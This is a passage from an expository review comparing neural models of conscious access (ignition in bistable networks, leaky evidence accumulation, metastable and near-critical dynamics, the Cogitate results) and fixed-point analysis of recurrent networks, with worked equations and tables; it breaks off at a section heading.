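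Klatzmann and colleagues note that the location of the ignited areas in their model fits GNW theory better than integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex. This is weak evidence, because they had required a prefrontal area to be bistable. The network of Castro and colleagues, which had no such requirement, no inhibitory feedback and no excitation gradient, ignited first in a mostly posterior core. The two results do not contradict each other, because Castro and colleagues modelled humans at rest, but they show how much the location depends on assumptions other than the connectome.

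The model also omits the layers of cortex, the different types of inhibitory neuron, and all structures outside the cortex, including the thalamus. Klatzmann and colleagues point out that the model could be right about ignition even if ignition is not a signature of conscious access. In that case, it would explain a widespread pattern of activity without explaining consciousness.

### A state that does not end by itself

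The high state in this model lasts until the trial ends or the vigilance current stops, whereas Sergent and colleagues found a period of sustained processing in people that lasted about 200 milliseconds. Klatzmann and colleagues include no adaptation current like the one that ended ignition in the 2005 workspace simulation, so their ignited state is a true attractor instead of a metastable one. They suggest that it shares a mechanism with the sustained activity of working memory. That is plausible when a person keeps thinking about a stimulus, but if the person notices it and then forgets it, something would have to end the activity.

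The lack of an end to the ignited state would matter most when a second stimulus arrives. Each area in the detection model has two excitatory populations, but Klatzmann and colleagues stimulated only one, and they leave masking, the attentional blink and binocular rivalry (in which each eye sees a different image) to future work. In a version of Mejías and colleagues' working-memory model, a distracting stimulus had to be about three times as strong as the original input to replace the item held in memory. If an ignited state in the detection model resisted replacement in the same way, the first target could block the second for as long as the state lasted, whereas the attentional blink ends after about half a second.

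Mejías and colleagues shut down sustained activity across the whole network by exciting the inhibitory neurons of four frontal areas for one second. A similar signal might end ignition in a brain, but another system would have to send it at the right moment, and the detection model does not include such a system.

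## Detection as evidence accumulation to a bound

In the detection model of Klatzmann and colleagues, noise determines which trials ignite, and a second stable state then turns small differences between trials into large ones. Decision-making researchers can explain hits and misses without that second state. They propose that the brain adds up noisy evidence for a stimulus over time, and that the person detects the stimulus if the total reaches a fixed level, called the bound. The Wong-Wang circuit can both add up evidence and settle into a stable state, but an accumulator does not have to settle into one.

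### One hump of evidence, two outcomes

Suppose a faint stimulus supplies evidence at an average rate, or drift, of 2 units per second. Noise makes the total vary between trials, with a standard deviation that grows as the square root of time and reaches 1 unit after one second. After 0.25 seconds, the total averages 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and its standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5. Across trials, the totals form a single bell curve, without separate peaks for seen and unseen trials.

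Now place a bound at 1. At the end of the 0.25 seconds, about 16 percent of the totals lie above it. Other trials reach the bound earlier and fall back. The probability of having reached a bound B by time T with drift d is

P = Φ((dT − B)/√T) + exp(2dB) × Φ((−B − dT)/√T)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here the two terms are 0.159 and 0.074, so about 23 percent of trials have crossed. If a person says "yes" whenever the total reaches the bound, identical stimuli produce two distinct outcomes.

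The same formula gives the detection curve. In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation across trials after 0.25 seconds. The last column describes a signal that is 1 if the trial has crossed the bound and 0 otherwise.

| Drift (per second) | Trials that cross | Mean total on trials that do not cross | Spread of totals that stop at the bound | Spread of an all-or-none signal triggered at the bound |
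|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Detection rises steeply, although the average evidence without a bound rises linearly from 0 to 2 and its spread stays at 0.5. A steep curve and two outcomes can therefore arise without two stable states. But variability peaks near the threshold only in the signal triggered by the crossing, not in the accumulated evidence.

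If a detector simply adds up evidence, noise alone carries the total to the bound on 32 percent of trials within one second and on 75 percent within ten. A person waiting for a stimulus at an unknown moment would repeatedly report one that had not occurred. A leak, which steadily pulls the total back toward zero, greatly reduces these false alarms.

### Awareness as a decision to engage

Much of the neural evidence for accumulation comes from monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Shadlen and Kiani (2011), in *Consciousness as a Decision to Engage*, describe how neurons in a visual area that signals motion fire at a steady, noisy rate while the dots are on the screen. Neurons in the parietal area LIP gradually raise their firing, roughly summing the difference between the signals for the two directions. About 70 milliseconds before the monkey moves its eyes, their firing reaches the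 same level whether the decision was fast or slow. Evidence shown after the monkey has committed to a choice has no effect.

Shadlen and Kiani propose that consciousness depends on similar commitments. A sleeping mother may wake at her baby's cry but not at a tornado alarm, so her brain must be evaluating sounds before she is conscious of them. In their view, waking is a decision to engage with the environment, and becoming aware of an object is a decision to engage with it in a particular way, such as one that allows her to report it. They suspect that the thalamus helps one circuit switch on another, but they do not know how.

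They also accept that many decisions to engage remain unconscious, so reaching a bound is not sufficient for awareness. They doubt that the brain has a global workspace, because they know of no central structure that can address the entire cortex. This objection is weaker against GNW theory, whose workspace neurons are spread over many areas.

Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, tested whether people feel that they have decided when the evidence reaches a bound. Five participants watched moving dots for up to 0.8 seconds, waited, and then indicated the direction. They also set a clock hand to where it had been when they felt they had decided. They generally felt they had decided sooner when the motion was stronger.

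The test relies on a link between speed and accuracy. In a model with one bound for each direction, at +B and −B, and a drift of kC, where C is the coherence of the dots and k the observer's sensitivity,

mean decision time = (B/kC) × tanh(BkC)

probability correct = 1/(1 + exp(−2BkC))

The same two constants, B and k, determine both decision time and accuracy. For the first participant, the clock settings gave B = 0.62 and k = 40.4. At 3.2 percent coherence, and ignoring a small bias, these values imply an average decision time of 0.32 seconds and 83 percent correct choices. Predictions made this way from the clock settings alone matched the choices of four of the five participants.

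Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review the distortions in such clock reports, such as people's tendency to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was. A constant error would not invalidate the test, because the model's fixed delay would absorb it. In the four successful cases, however, the fitted delay ranged from 0.13 to 0.79 seconds. Judging from monkey recordings, a visual signal needs roughly 0.2 seconds to reach the accumulating neurons. The shortest fitted delay is less than that, so the settings cannot be taken as literal times.

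The experiment also concerned awareness of having decided, and participants may well have been aware of the dots throughout. Applying the result to detection requires the further assumption, which Kang and colleagues present as speculation, that a content becomes conscious when the brain completes a provisional decision to report it. Shadlen (2026), in *Conscious and nonconscious thought*, adds that the intended report must be addressed to oneself or another mind like one's own, but need never be made.

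People can also accumulate evidence they are barely aware of. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, participants combined information from a series of hard-to-see arrows, though less accurately than from clearly visible ones. Any accumulation account of awareness therefore has to place the difference between aware and unaware processing at the bound or after it.

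### Fitting a leaky accumulator to detection

Pereira, Megevand and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, applied the account to detection. They recorded from a patient with epilepsy who had a grid of 96 microelectrodes in the left posterior parietal cortex. A device vibrated the patient's right wrist for 100 milliseconds, at an intensity near the threshold of feeling. Over three experiments, they isolated 368 probable single neurons.

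In the first experiment, the patient pressed a key to report feeling a vibration, detected 41 percent of the vibrations, and responded after 0.71 seconds on average. Of 186 neurons, 81 fired differently on hits and misses. In 14 of these, the slope of the firing before the key press correlated with response time. The strongest correlations were in the direction that accumulation implies, with steeper rises before faster responses. This is weaker evidence of gradual accumulation than it seems, because the researchers measured the slope by fitting a straight line to each trial, and a sudden jump just before the key press would also give a flatter line on slow trials.

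In the second experiment, the patient waited at least a second before reporting whether there had been a vibration and how confident they were, which separated detection from the movement of pressing a key. In 17 of 86 neurons, firing depended on detection and confidence together, mainly because it was higher on confident hits. A bistable network does not readily explain such graded firing. In Klatzmann and colleagues' model, for instance, prefrontal firing on hits was the same for weak and strong stimuli.

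In the third experiment, the patient had no task and could let the mind wander while receiving vibrations of up to five times the threshold intensity. Fourteen of 96 neurons fired more for stronger vibrations. Pereira and colleagues conclude that accumulation doesn't depend on reporting. These neurons did respond without a task, but so would neurons that followed the intensity of the stimulus without accumulating evidence.

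The fourth experiment moved to 18 healthy volunteers and recordings from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Each completed up to 500 trials, a fifth of them without a vibration. The researchers modelled the accumulated evidence A as

dA/dt = d(t) − λA + noise

where A cannot fall below zero. The drift d is zero until the signal from the wrist arrives. It then jumps to a level that varies between trials, stays there for 100 milliseconds and decays. The leak λ pulls A back toward zero. The model detects a vibration if A reaches the bound at any moment during a three-second window. Reaching the bound does not stop the process, so A can continue to rise before it leaks away. The highest value of A determines confidence. A peak far above the bound gives a confident "yes", and one far below it gives a confident "no".

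The researchers fitted the model to each volunteer's hit and false-alarm rates and to their average EEG signal on hits and on misses. Two further parameters converted the peak of A into a confidence rating. The simulated and actual confidence distributions correlated at about 0.8 on average for hits, misses and correct "no" answers, but only 0.33 for false alarms. An alternative model, in which confidence was random whenever A stayed below the bound, fitted clearly worse.

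The fit shows that one accumulator can account for detection and confidence together. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the brain response, because the researchers built the EEG signal from the mixture of electrodes that best separated hits from misses. A difference between the average signals for hits and misses was therefore expected, and the model only had to match how that difference developed over time. The researchers did not compare the accumulator with a bistable model.

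The later study *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports* extends the account to vision, using recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 29 participants. In visual, inferior frontal and anterior insular cortex, the steepness of the rise in fast electrical activity correlated with response time. The preprint, *Cortical evidence accumulation for perceptual experience occurs irrespective of reports*, adds that the signal in ventral visual cortex distinguished seen from unseen stimuli and, when participants simply watched, strong from weak ones.

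### Telling an accumulator from a bistable network

Bistable networks and accumulators can differ in their activity after the stimulus ends. A bistable network either returns to rest or stays high. A leaky accumulator decays from whatever level it has reached, and an accumulator without a leak holds any level indefinitely. *Leaky evidence accumulation accounts for perceptual confidence and subjective duration* describes a model in which a percept remains conscious while the accumulated evidence stays above a threshold. If the evidence stops when the total is at twice the threshold, the percept lasts another 0.69 leak time constants, or 1.39 if the total is at four times the threshold. Stronger brief stimuli should therefore produce longer percepts. In the 2005 workspace simulation, by contrast, all short stimuli produced ignition of about the same length.

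However, the brain may not keep the total in the same place where it accumulates the evidence. In *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, Parés-Pujolràs, Geuzebroek and colleagues (2026) had people judge up to two pulses of motion separated by a gap. Participants used both pulses but gave the second too little weight. The researchers conclude that the brain accumulates evidence locally and maintains the result at another level. If so, a lasting signal after a brief stimulus would not show how the accumulator itself works.

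A second possible test is the distribution of activity across trials at a fixed time after the stimulus. An accumulator without a bound produces a single peak, and even on missed trials its activity should be higher for stronger stimuli, as in the third column of the table. In a bistable network, activity on missed trials returns to baseline, although it may still be falling shortly after a stimulus near the threshold.

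The trade-off between stimulus duration and strength distinguishes the models less clearly. In an accumulator without a leak, halving the drift exactly doubles the time the average total takes to reach the bound. In the one-population network with w = 1, halving the input from 0.5 to 0.25 made the required pulse about 3.7 times as long, and sufficiently weak inputs failed at any duration. But a leaky accumulator also has a minimum strength, because the leak eventually balances a weak drift. If its bound is about 44 percent of the level that the stronger input would eventually reach, halving that input also makes the required duration about 3.7 times as long. Duration data can therefore rule out accumulation without a leak, but they may not distinguish a leaky accumulator from a bistable network.

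Hysteresis would be more informative. A leaky accumulator settles at one average total for each drift, so it shows no hysteresis when the drift changes slowly. Reports could still show apparent hysteresis. In the model of subjective duration, the threshold for perceiving a stimulus can be lower than the threshold for reporting it. If people announced a stimulus at the higher threshold and its disappearance at the lower one, their reports would switch on at a higher drift than they switched off, even without bistability in the underlying activity. The test therefore needs neural recordings as well as reports.

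All these comparisons become harder if the bound is absorbing, meaning that the process stops there and keeps its result. A trial that has crossed the bound then remains detected even if the stimulus disappears, just as a network in a high attractor stays there after its input ends. A modeler can impose absorption as a rule, but a brain needs some mechanism to hold the outcome, and a self-sustaining circuit is an obvious candidate. The Wong-Wang circuit provides one without any explicit bound. Shadlen similarly regards the activity that persists in LIP after a flash as a provisional commitment.

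Pereira and colleagues chose a non-absorbing bound, meaning that accumulation continues after the bound is crossed. They did so partly because the neurons in their first experiment kept increasing their firing briefly after the key press, whereas LIP firing in monkeys drops sharply after the decision. Their model thus offers an account of detection itself that does not need two stable states, but they suggest that crossing the bound might trigger ignition in the rest of the brain. In that case, accumulation would explain which trials ignite, and a separate mechanism would have to explain the ignited state.

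### Two kinds of trial without a task

The strongest challenge to a pure accumulator comes from a study of faint vowels by Sergent and colleagues, who compared a session with a listening task to a passive session without one. Each session had 960 trials, 160 at each of five sound levels and 160 with background noise alone. In the passive session, participants did unrelated things between sounds, such as clicking when a green circle appeared or answering a quiz question.

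For each participant and moment in time, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the EEG of the loudest vowels from that of noise alone. A trial's distance from the classifier's dividing line then measured how strongly the brain had responded. They compared three descriptions of how this measure varies between trials:

- In the null model, the responses form one bell curve, which is the same at every sound level.
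- In the unimodal model, they form one bell curve whose centre rises along an S-curve as the sound gets louder. Its width is a linear function of its centre.
- In the bifurcation model, they form two bell curves of equal width. The low one stays where it is for noise alone. The high one can move upward with louder sounds, and the share of trials that belong to it rises along an S-curve.

These descriptions have two, six and seven adjustable parameters, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. Sergent and colleagues therefore fitted each model to four fifths of a participant's trials and measured how well it predicted the remaining fifth. They repeated this for five such divisions and for successive 30-millisecond windows, then combined all participants' scores to estimate the probability that each model was the most common in the population. That probability was mostly above 95 percent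 for the bifurcation model from 250 to 700 milliseconds, and the unimodal model then led again until 900.

This comparison covered the session with the task. Without a task, the main evidence is the peak in variability, which moved to slightly louder sounds, as expected when people are not listening for them. The researchers also occasionally asked participants what was on their minds, and 19 percent of the answers were "the sound". Whether the preceding brain response belonged to the high or the low group predicted these answers. Seven other people who never did the listening task showed the same pattern, so a habit carried over from that task cannot explain it.

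Sergent and colleagues object that accumulation models place the split between reported and unreported stimuli at the decision stage, whereas their participants showed this split when they had no decision to make. A supporter of accumulation can reply that a bound may operate without an instruction to decide. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people committed to a decision before they could respond, although they knew a question was coming. Shadlen's idea of a provisional intention to report goes further, because it requires no question at all. But if every case of noticing counts as a provisional decision, an experiment without a task cannot count against the theory.

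The model comparison is also compatible with accumulation to a bound. The bifurcation model is a mixture of two bell curves and does not specify what produces them, so it would also fit an all-or-none signal triggered by an accumulator. The spread of that signal would peak near the threshold, as in the last column of the table. The unimodal model cannot produce such a peak because its width can only rise or fall steadily with its centre. Rejecting the unimodal model therefore rules out only this kind of smooth response.

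The missed trials are harder for accumulation to explain. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, activity on trials that participants rated as unheard stayed at the level of noise alone however loud the vowel was, as the bifurcation model predicts. In the worked example, the average total on missed trials climbs from 0.31 to 0.75 as the drift increases from 2 to 8. If the EEG measured the accumulating total, it should have shown some of that rise. A supporter of accumulation could answer that by this time the EEG mostly reflects what happens after the total reaches the bound, and that the graded responses before 250 milliseconds are the accumulation itself.

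If that answer is right, crossings should occur at different times on different trials, and later on average for fainter sounds, so the split between high and low trials should also develop later for fainter sounds. Pereira and colleagues' model could be fitted to single trials to check this, but they fitted its EEG component to averages over hits and over misses, which cannot show whether the distribution of individual trials has one peak or two.

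## Metastable and near-critical brain models

Accumulation can explain which trials ignite, but not what state the rest of the brain enters afterwards. In most simulations of ignition, that state is an attractor, which adaptation eventually ends in some models. Two other kinds of model do not need an attractor. In metastable models, brain areas coordinate in short-lived patterns and never settle into one. In near-critical models, recurrent excitation is almost strong enough to make activity grow uncontrollably, so a small input can have large and lasting effects.

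### Patterns that form and dissolve

Emmanuelle Tognoli and Scott Kelso's idea of a metastable brain grew out of research on movement. In the 1980s, Kelso had people move one finger of each hand from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up. At a critical speed, the fingers switched to moving toward and away from each other. Attractors can describe this switch, since the parallel pattern stops being stable and the movement shifts to the other. Metastability arises when the natural speeds of the two parts differ so much that no stable pattern remains.

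A simple equation for two rhythms shows what happens then. Let φ be the phase difference, meaning how far one rhythm is ahead of the other in its cycle. Let d be the difference between their natural speeds and k the strength of their coupling:

dφ/dt = d − k sin φ

The phase difference φ between the two rhythms changes at the rate d − k sin φ. With k = 1 and d = 0.95, the two terms can cancel, and the rhythms lock at a fixed phase difference. With d = 1.05 they never cancel, so there is no fixed point. But φ changes at a rate of only 0.05 where sin φ is 1, compared with 2.05 on the opposite side of the cycle, so the rhythms spend about 77 percent of their time in the quarter of the cycle around the slow point. They seem to lock, drift apart, and soon seem to lock again.

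Each episode ends without adaptation or an outside signal, as GNW theory requires of an ignited state. However, nothing in the equation makes the start all-or-none. A full cycle takes about 14 units of time when d is 1.1, 20 when it is 1.05 and 44 when it is 1.01, so a stimulus that shifted the speeds slightly would lengthen or shorten an episode in a graded way. If d rose and fell slowly, the rhythms would also unlock and relock at the same value of d, without hysteresis. A metastable model of ignition would need another mechanism to give the stimulus a threshold.

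The ignited state in the 2005 workspace simulation is metastable in a different way, because adaptation gradually destroys an attractor. This mechanism depends on how strong the adaptation is. In *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023) simulated a patch of cortex in which stronger adaptation made neurons fall silent soon after a stimulus, as they do in deep sleep.

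### Large responses without a second state

The simplest near-critical network is the one-population loop without its S-curve:

dx/dt = −x + wx + I

Activity x stops changing when x = I/(1 − w), where I is the input and w is the strength of the recurrent connections. The steady response is 10 times the input at w = 0.9 and 100 times the input at w = 0.99. At w = 1, activity grows without limit. Below w = 1, each input has exactly one steady state, and doubling the input doubles the response.

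This gain takes time to build. With w = 0.99, activity needs 100 time constants to cover 63 percent of the distance to its steady level. A pulse of strength 1 that lasts one time constant raises x to 0.63 without feedback, 0.95 with w = 0.9 and 0.995 with w = 0.99. So for the brief flashes used in ignition experiments, moving closer to runaway hardly increases the peak and mainly makes the activity last longer. Balanced amplification, as in the macaque model of Joglekar and colleagues, can produce a large peak within a few time constants.

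Noise and a readout threshold can nevertheless make a proportional response look all-or-none. Suppose w is 0.99, the input is steady, and noise makes activity vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Another system, such as the one that produces a spoken report, responds only when activity exceeds 5.

| Input | Average activity | Trials reported | Average on unreported trials | Average on reported trials |
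|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 2% | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 16% | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 50% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 84% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 98% | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Reports go from rare to nearly certain while average activity little more than doubles. Activity forms one bell curve at every input strength, and only the reports fall into two groups. In such a network, activity on unreported trials should therefore grow with the input. Sergent and colleagues found no such growth between 300 and 400 milliseconds after a faint vowel, so the late brain response they measured does not look like the output of a proportional amplifier.

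Variation in the feedback itself could separate the trials further. If w were 0.9 on some trials and 0.99 on others, perhaps because vigilance fluctuates, the same steady input would produce responses that differ tenfold. The responses would have two peaks only if w fell into two groups. If w varied evenly between 0.9 and 0.99, they would have one peak and a long upper tail.

A network with w = 0.99 has no hysteresis, but a test to confirm this would have to raise and lower the input slowly, over at least several hundred time constants, so that activity can keep up.

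### A network at the edge of extinction

*The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (Tagliazucchi, 2017) applied criticality directly to conscious access, though its model does not amplify input in proportion to its strength. The model divides the human cortex into 998 regions, with connections averaged from brain scans of five men. At each step a region is inactive, active or refractory. An inactive region becomes active if the connections from its active neighbours add up to more than a threshold T. An active region becomes refractory at the next step, and a refractory region has a 10 percent chance per step of becoming inactive again. Regions never become active spontaneously, so once all activity stops, it does not restart.

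Tagliazucchi activated one visual or auditory region and ran 1,000 trials at each value of T. The probability that activity would sustain itself changed steeply with T, and outcomes varied most at the critical value, about 0.045. At this value, activity first swept through the network, then continued at an intermediate level with irregular fluctuations. The information shared between regions also peaked there, and Φ, integrated information theory's measure of how much a whole system exceeds its parts, peaked at about the same value.

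The article describes the two sides of the critical value inconsistently. Under the model's rule, a higher T makes spreading harder, yet the article reports a quickly fading sweep at low T and near-constant activity at high T. The sweep may fade because activity spreads so easily at low T that nearly all regions fire together and then become refractory together.

Unlike the linear loop, this network can either fall silent or sustain its activity from the same starting point. Because an attractor can be a set of states, the model is closer to bistability than the term "criticality" suggests, although the activity could eventually die out by chance. The model does not show how a stimulus of increasing strength would affect one particular brain, because every run begins with a single active region and T combines the strength of the stimulus with the excitability of the cortex.

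To imitate masking, Tagliazucchi activated the same region twice. The second activation rarely became self-sustaining if it came soon after the first. He compares this with backward masking, but in backward masking the later pattern hides the earlier one, so the simulation looks more like the attentional blink.

Tagliazucchi doesn't explain what would keep a brain at the critical value, though he suggests that changes in synaptic strength might. In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics* (2015), Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues had already linked the loss of consciousness to a move away from that value.

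### Intrinsic ignition

Gustavo Deco, Morten Kringelbach and their colleagues use the word ignition in a different sense. Their "intrinsic ignition" is a brain region's ability to spread its activity to other regions without a stimulus. *Novel Intrinsic Ignition Method Measuring Local-Global Integration Characterizes Wakefulness and Deep Sleep* (Deco, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2017) measured it in brain scans of 18 people, awake and in deep sleep, with the brain divided into 90 regions.

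An event begins whenever a region's signal rises above a set threshold. Over the next four scans, about eight seconds, the researchers calculated how synchronized each pair of regions was and found the largest group of regions linked by synchrony. The size of this group depends on how strict the criterion for synchrony is, so they combined the results across all criteria. A region's intrinsic ignition is the average of this combined value over all its events. It was higher in wakefulness than in deep sleep in all 90 regions.

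Deco and colleagues then simulated each region as a slow oscillator with a cycle of roughly 14 to 25 seconds, matching the rhythms of the scans. They set every oscillator exactly at the boundary between a regime where disturbances fade and one where the oscillation sustains itself. They took the connections between regions from scans of 16 other people and scaled their strength by a single number, G. The simulated synchrony best matched that of waking brains at G = 0.3, where intrinsic ignition also differed most between regions. The best match for deep sleep came at a lower G, where these differences were below their maximum. The researchers interpret large differences as a sign of a strongly hierarchical brain.

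Intrinsic ignition measures how much synchrony follows the events that every region produces, with no threshold between failure and success. The simulation has no second attractor either. An oscillator's amplitude grows smoothly from zero as it crosses the boundary, like the fast oscillations in the 2005 workspace simulation, and the coupling only pulls the regions' signals toward one another. Without noise, all activity would slowly die away. Castro and colleagues, by contrast, define ignition as a switch from a stable low-activity state to a stable high-activity state.

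Deco and colleagues call the response to a stimulus "extrinsic ignition" and suggest that it comes from the same recurrent loops as intrinsic ignition. That is plausible, but their data cover only resting brains and changes over seconds. When they ranked the regions by intrinsic ignition, the values formed a smooth curve, without the clear boundary between workspace regions and the rest that they expected from GNW theory. They still consider the result compatible with the theory because some regions score much higher than others.

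### A response at onset but not at offset

The models also differ in how long an ignited state should last. The best evidence comes from the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of GNW theory and integrated information theory agreed on predictions in advance and left the data collection and analysis to neutral researchers. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first experiment.

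The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each and watched for rare targets. The team recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them, magnetoencephalography in 102, and electrodes inside the brain in the other 34, who had epilepsy. The researchers concentrated on images that did not matter for the task.

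*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes a workspace that ignites only when it has to update the brain's internal model of the world. A constant picture needs no update, so activity can return to baseline while the content is stored silently, probably in temporarily altered synapses. Global neuronal workspace theory therefore predicted a brief prefrontal response when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the image was visible.

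Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 99 responded to the onset of images of any category, and 24 had an onset response that depended on the category. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects for only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image lasted. No prefrontal electrode showed the predicted pair of responses at image onset and offset. The analysis was able to detect such pairs, because it found them at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A more flexible search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came earlier than predicted. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was shown.

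Ferrante and colleagues call the missing offset response the most substantial challenge to GNW theory. What a person sees changes when an image disappears, and insensitive measurement is unlikely to explain the missing response because the onset responses were strong.

Dehaene, a member of the consortium, replies in his lecture on separating awareness from report (Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*) that the offset response was "NOT a core prediction". He thinks participants were briefly aware of each image and then turned their thoughts elsewhere, so they never consciously registered its disappearance. The protocol did limit the prediction to cases where "this offset is consciously detected". But the agreed criteria also counted a missing offset response as a challenge to the theory, and the experiment did not measure whether participants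 noticed the offsets, so this condition can excuse any missing response.

The follow-up *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* provides an indirect measurement, based on the delay in people's responses to the second of two overlapping tasks. Participants responded to sounds that came when an image appeared or disappeared. The image's appearance delayed their responses even when it was irrelevant to the task, while its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. This supports Dehaene's explanation if the delay tracks awareness, but a person might notice a disappearance that takes too little processing to delay a response. Dehaene proposes making the disappearance matter to participants, for instance by having an object pass behind a screen, which would be a more direct test.

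Another reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, stresses that all the images were clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This also limits what the onset response can prove, because visible images might evoke it for reasons other than awareness.

### What the duration implies for the models

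The missing offset response is only weak evidence against the simulations of ignition, because the prediction assumes that the workspace updates an internal model, which none of the simulated networks contains. The short onset response is a greater problem. The prefrontal high state in Klatzmann and colleagues' model would far outlast the recorded response. The 2005 simulation includes adaptation, but with long stimuli its activity lasted as long as the stimulus. This conflicts with the prefrontal recordings if its higher areas behaved the same way. A near-critical loop also keeps responding for as long as its input continues.

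However, the input to the prefrontal cortex may itself be brief. Most face-selective electrodes at the back of the brain responded mainly at onset, and only 8 of 53 stayed active throughout. With a brief input, both the 2005 simulation and a loop with moderate gain would produce a response of about the right length. If the loop's time constant is 20 milliseconds, activity that fades over 200 milliseconds implies a w of about 0.9 and a tenfold gain. With a w of 0.99, the activity would fade over two seconds.

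Dehaene now describes ignition as a metastable bout lasting about 200 milliseconds, but Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still refer to a bifurcation into a "sustained, broadly distributed neural state". The two descriptions are compatible if "sustained" means only that the state outlasts the first wave of activity.

Researchers also disagree about whether a stable pattern appears when people don't report what they see. In Cohen (2024), classifiers trained on one moment succeeded at later moments only when participants gave a report, but a brain wave at about 250 to 300 milliseconds tracked awareness with or without one. Dehaene cites a reanalysis of other experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which found patterns that stayed stable for a time after 200 milliseconds whenever participants were aware of the images, even without a report.

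The length of the bout also seems to depend on what comes next. Dehaene describes recordings by Bellet and colleagues from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that passively watched a new picture every 100 milliseconds. The neurons encoded each picture, but the late amplification was much shorter. In the 2005 simulation, an ignited content blocks its rivals for 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the simulated network would miss most of the pictures in such a stream. The comparison assumes that the monkeys consciously saw every picture, which is hard to establish without a report from them.

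## Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

The modellers in the previous sections chose their networks' connections by hand, or took them from anatomical data and tuned the rest until the activity looked right. To train a network, researchers instead specify a task, and an algorithm adjusts the connections until the outputs are correct. Nobody specifies the activity that produces those outputs, so researchers have to check after training whether the network has two stable states. They have mostly studied recurrent neural networks, which keep a list of numbers h, the hidden state, and update it at each step by the rule h → F(h, x), where x is the current input.

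### Searching for states that do not move

The simplest test is to run the network from many starting states and note where it settles. This finds attractors but misses the unstable states between them, which determine how large an input must be to switch the network. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both. It minimises a measure of speed, which a recent survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), gives in this form:

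q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one update, so it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The search has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and collect a few hundred of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each of them, hold x constant and adjust h little by little so that q falls, until it stops falling.
3. Keep the end points where q is practically zero and remove duplicates.
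4. At each remaining point, compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a tiny disturbance of h changes in one update. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink.

If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all small disturbances die out and the point is an attractor. If some have magnitudes above 1 and others below, the point is a saddle. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a disturbance takes about 1,000 updates to fall to 37 percent of its original size.

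### A single unit

The smallest example is one unit with the update h → tanh(wh + I), where I is the input and w is the strength of the unit's connection to itself. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 at zero. Near a fixed point h*, each update multiplies a small disturbance by w(1 − h*²).

With no input, h = 0 is a fixed point for any w, and the factor there is w. If w is 0.9, disturbances shrink and the unit has no other fixed point. If w is 1.5, they grow, and the unit moves to one of two other fixed points, at about +0.86 and −0.86. The factor at both is 1.5 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.39, so both are attractors.

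Minimising q can lead to an unstable fixed point, even when the unit's dynamics lead to a stable one. A unit with w = 1.5 that starts at h = 0.1 moves away from zero and settles at 0.86. Minimising q from the same start leads to the unstable point at 0, as it does from any start between about −0.44 and 0.44.

An attractor disappears when its factor reaches 1. For w = 1.5 this happens at h = ±0.577, where h² = 1 − 1/1.5. The input that makes h = −0.577 a fixed point is 0.866 − 0.658, or about 0.21. The low state disappears when the input rises above 0.21, and the high state disappears when it falls below −0.21.

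| w | Stable states without input | Inputs that allow two stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | None |
| 1.1 | −0.50 and 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.86 and 0.86 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.96 and 0.96 | −0.53 to 0.53 |

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, prove that a unit with positive w has one stable state when w is at most 1, and two when w is greater than 1 and the input is within a limited range. A unit with w = 1.5 has a threshold for brief inputs. If h starts at −0.86, a pulse of 1.28 lasting one update raises it to just below zero, and it then falls back to −0.86. A pulse of 1.30 raises h to just above zero, and it then continues to +0.86.

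### What the search can miss

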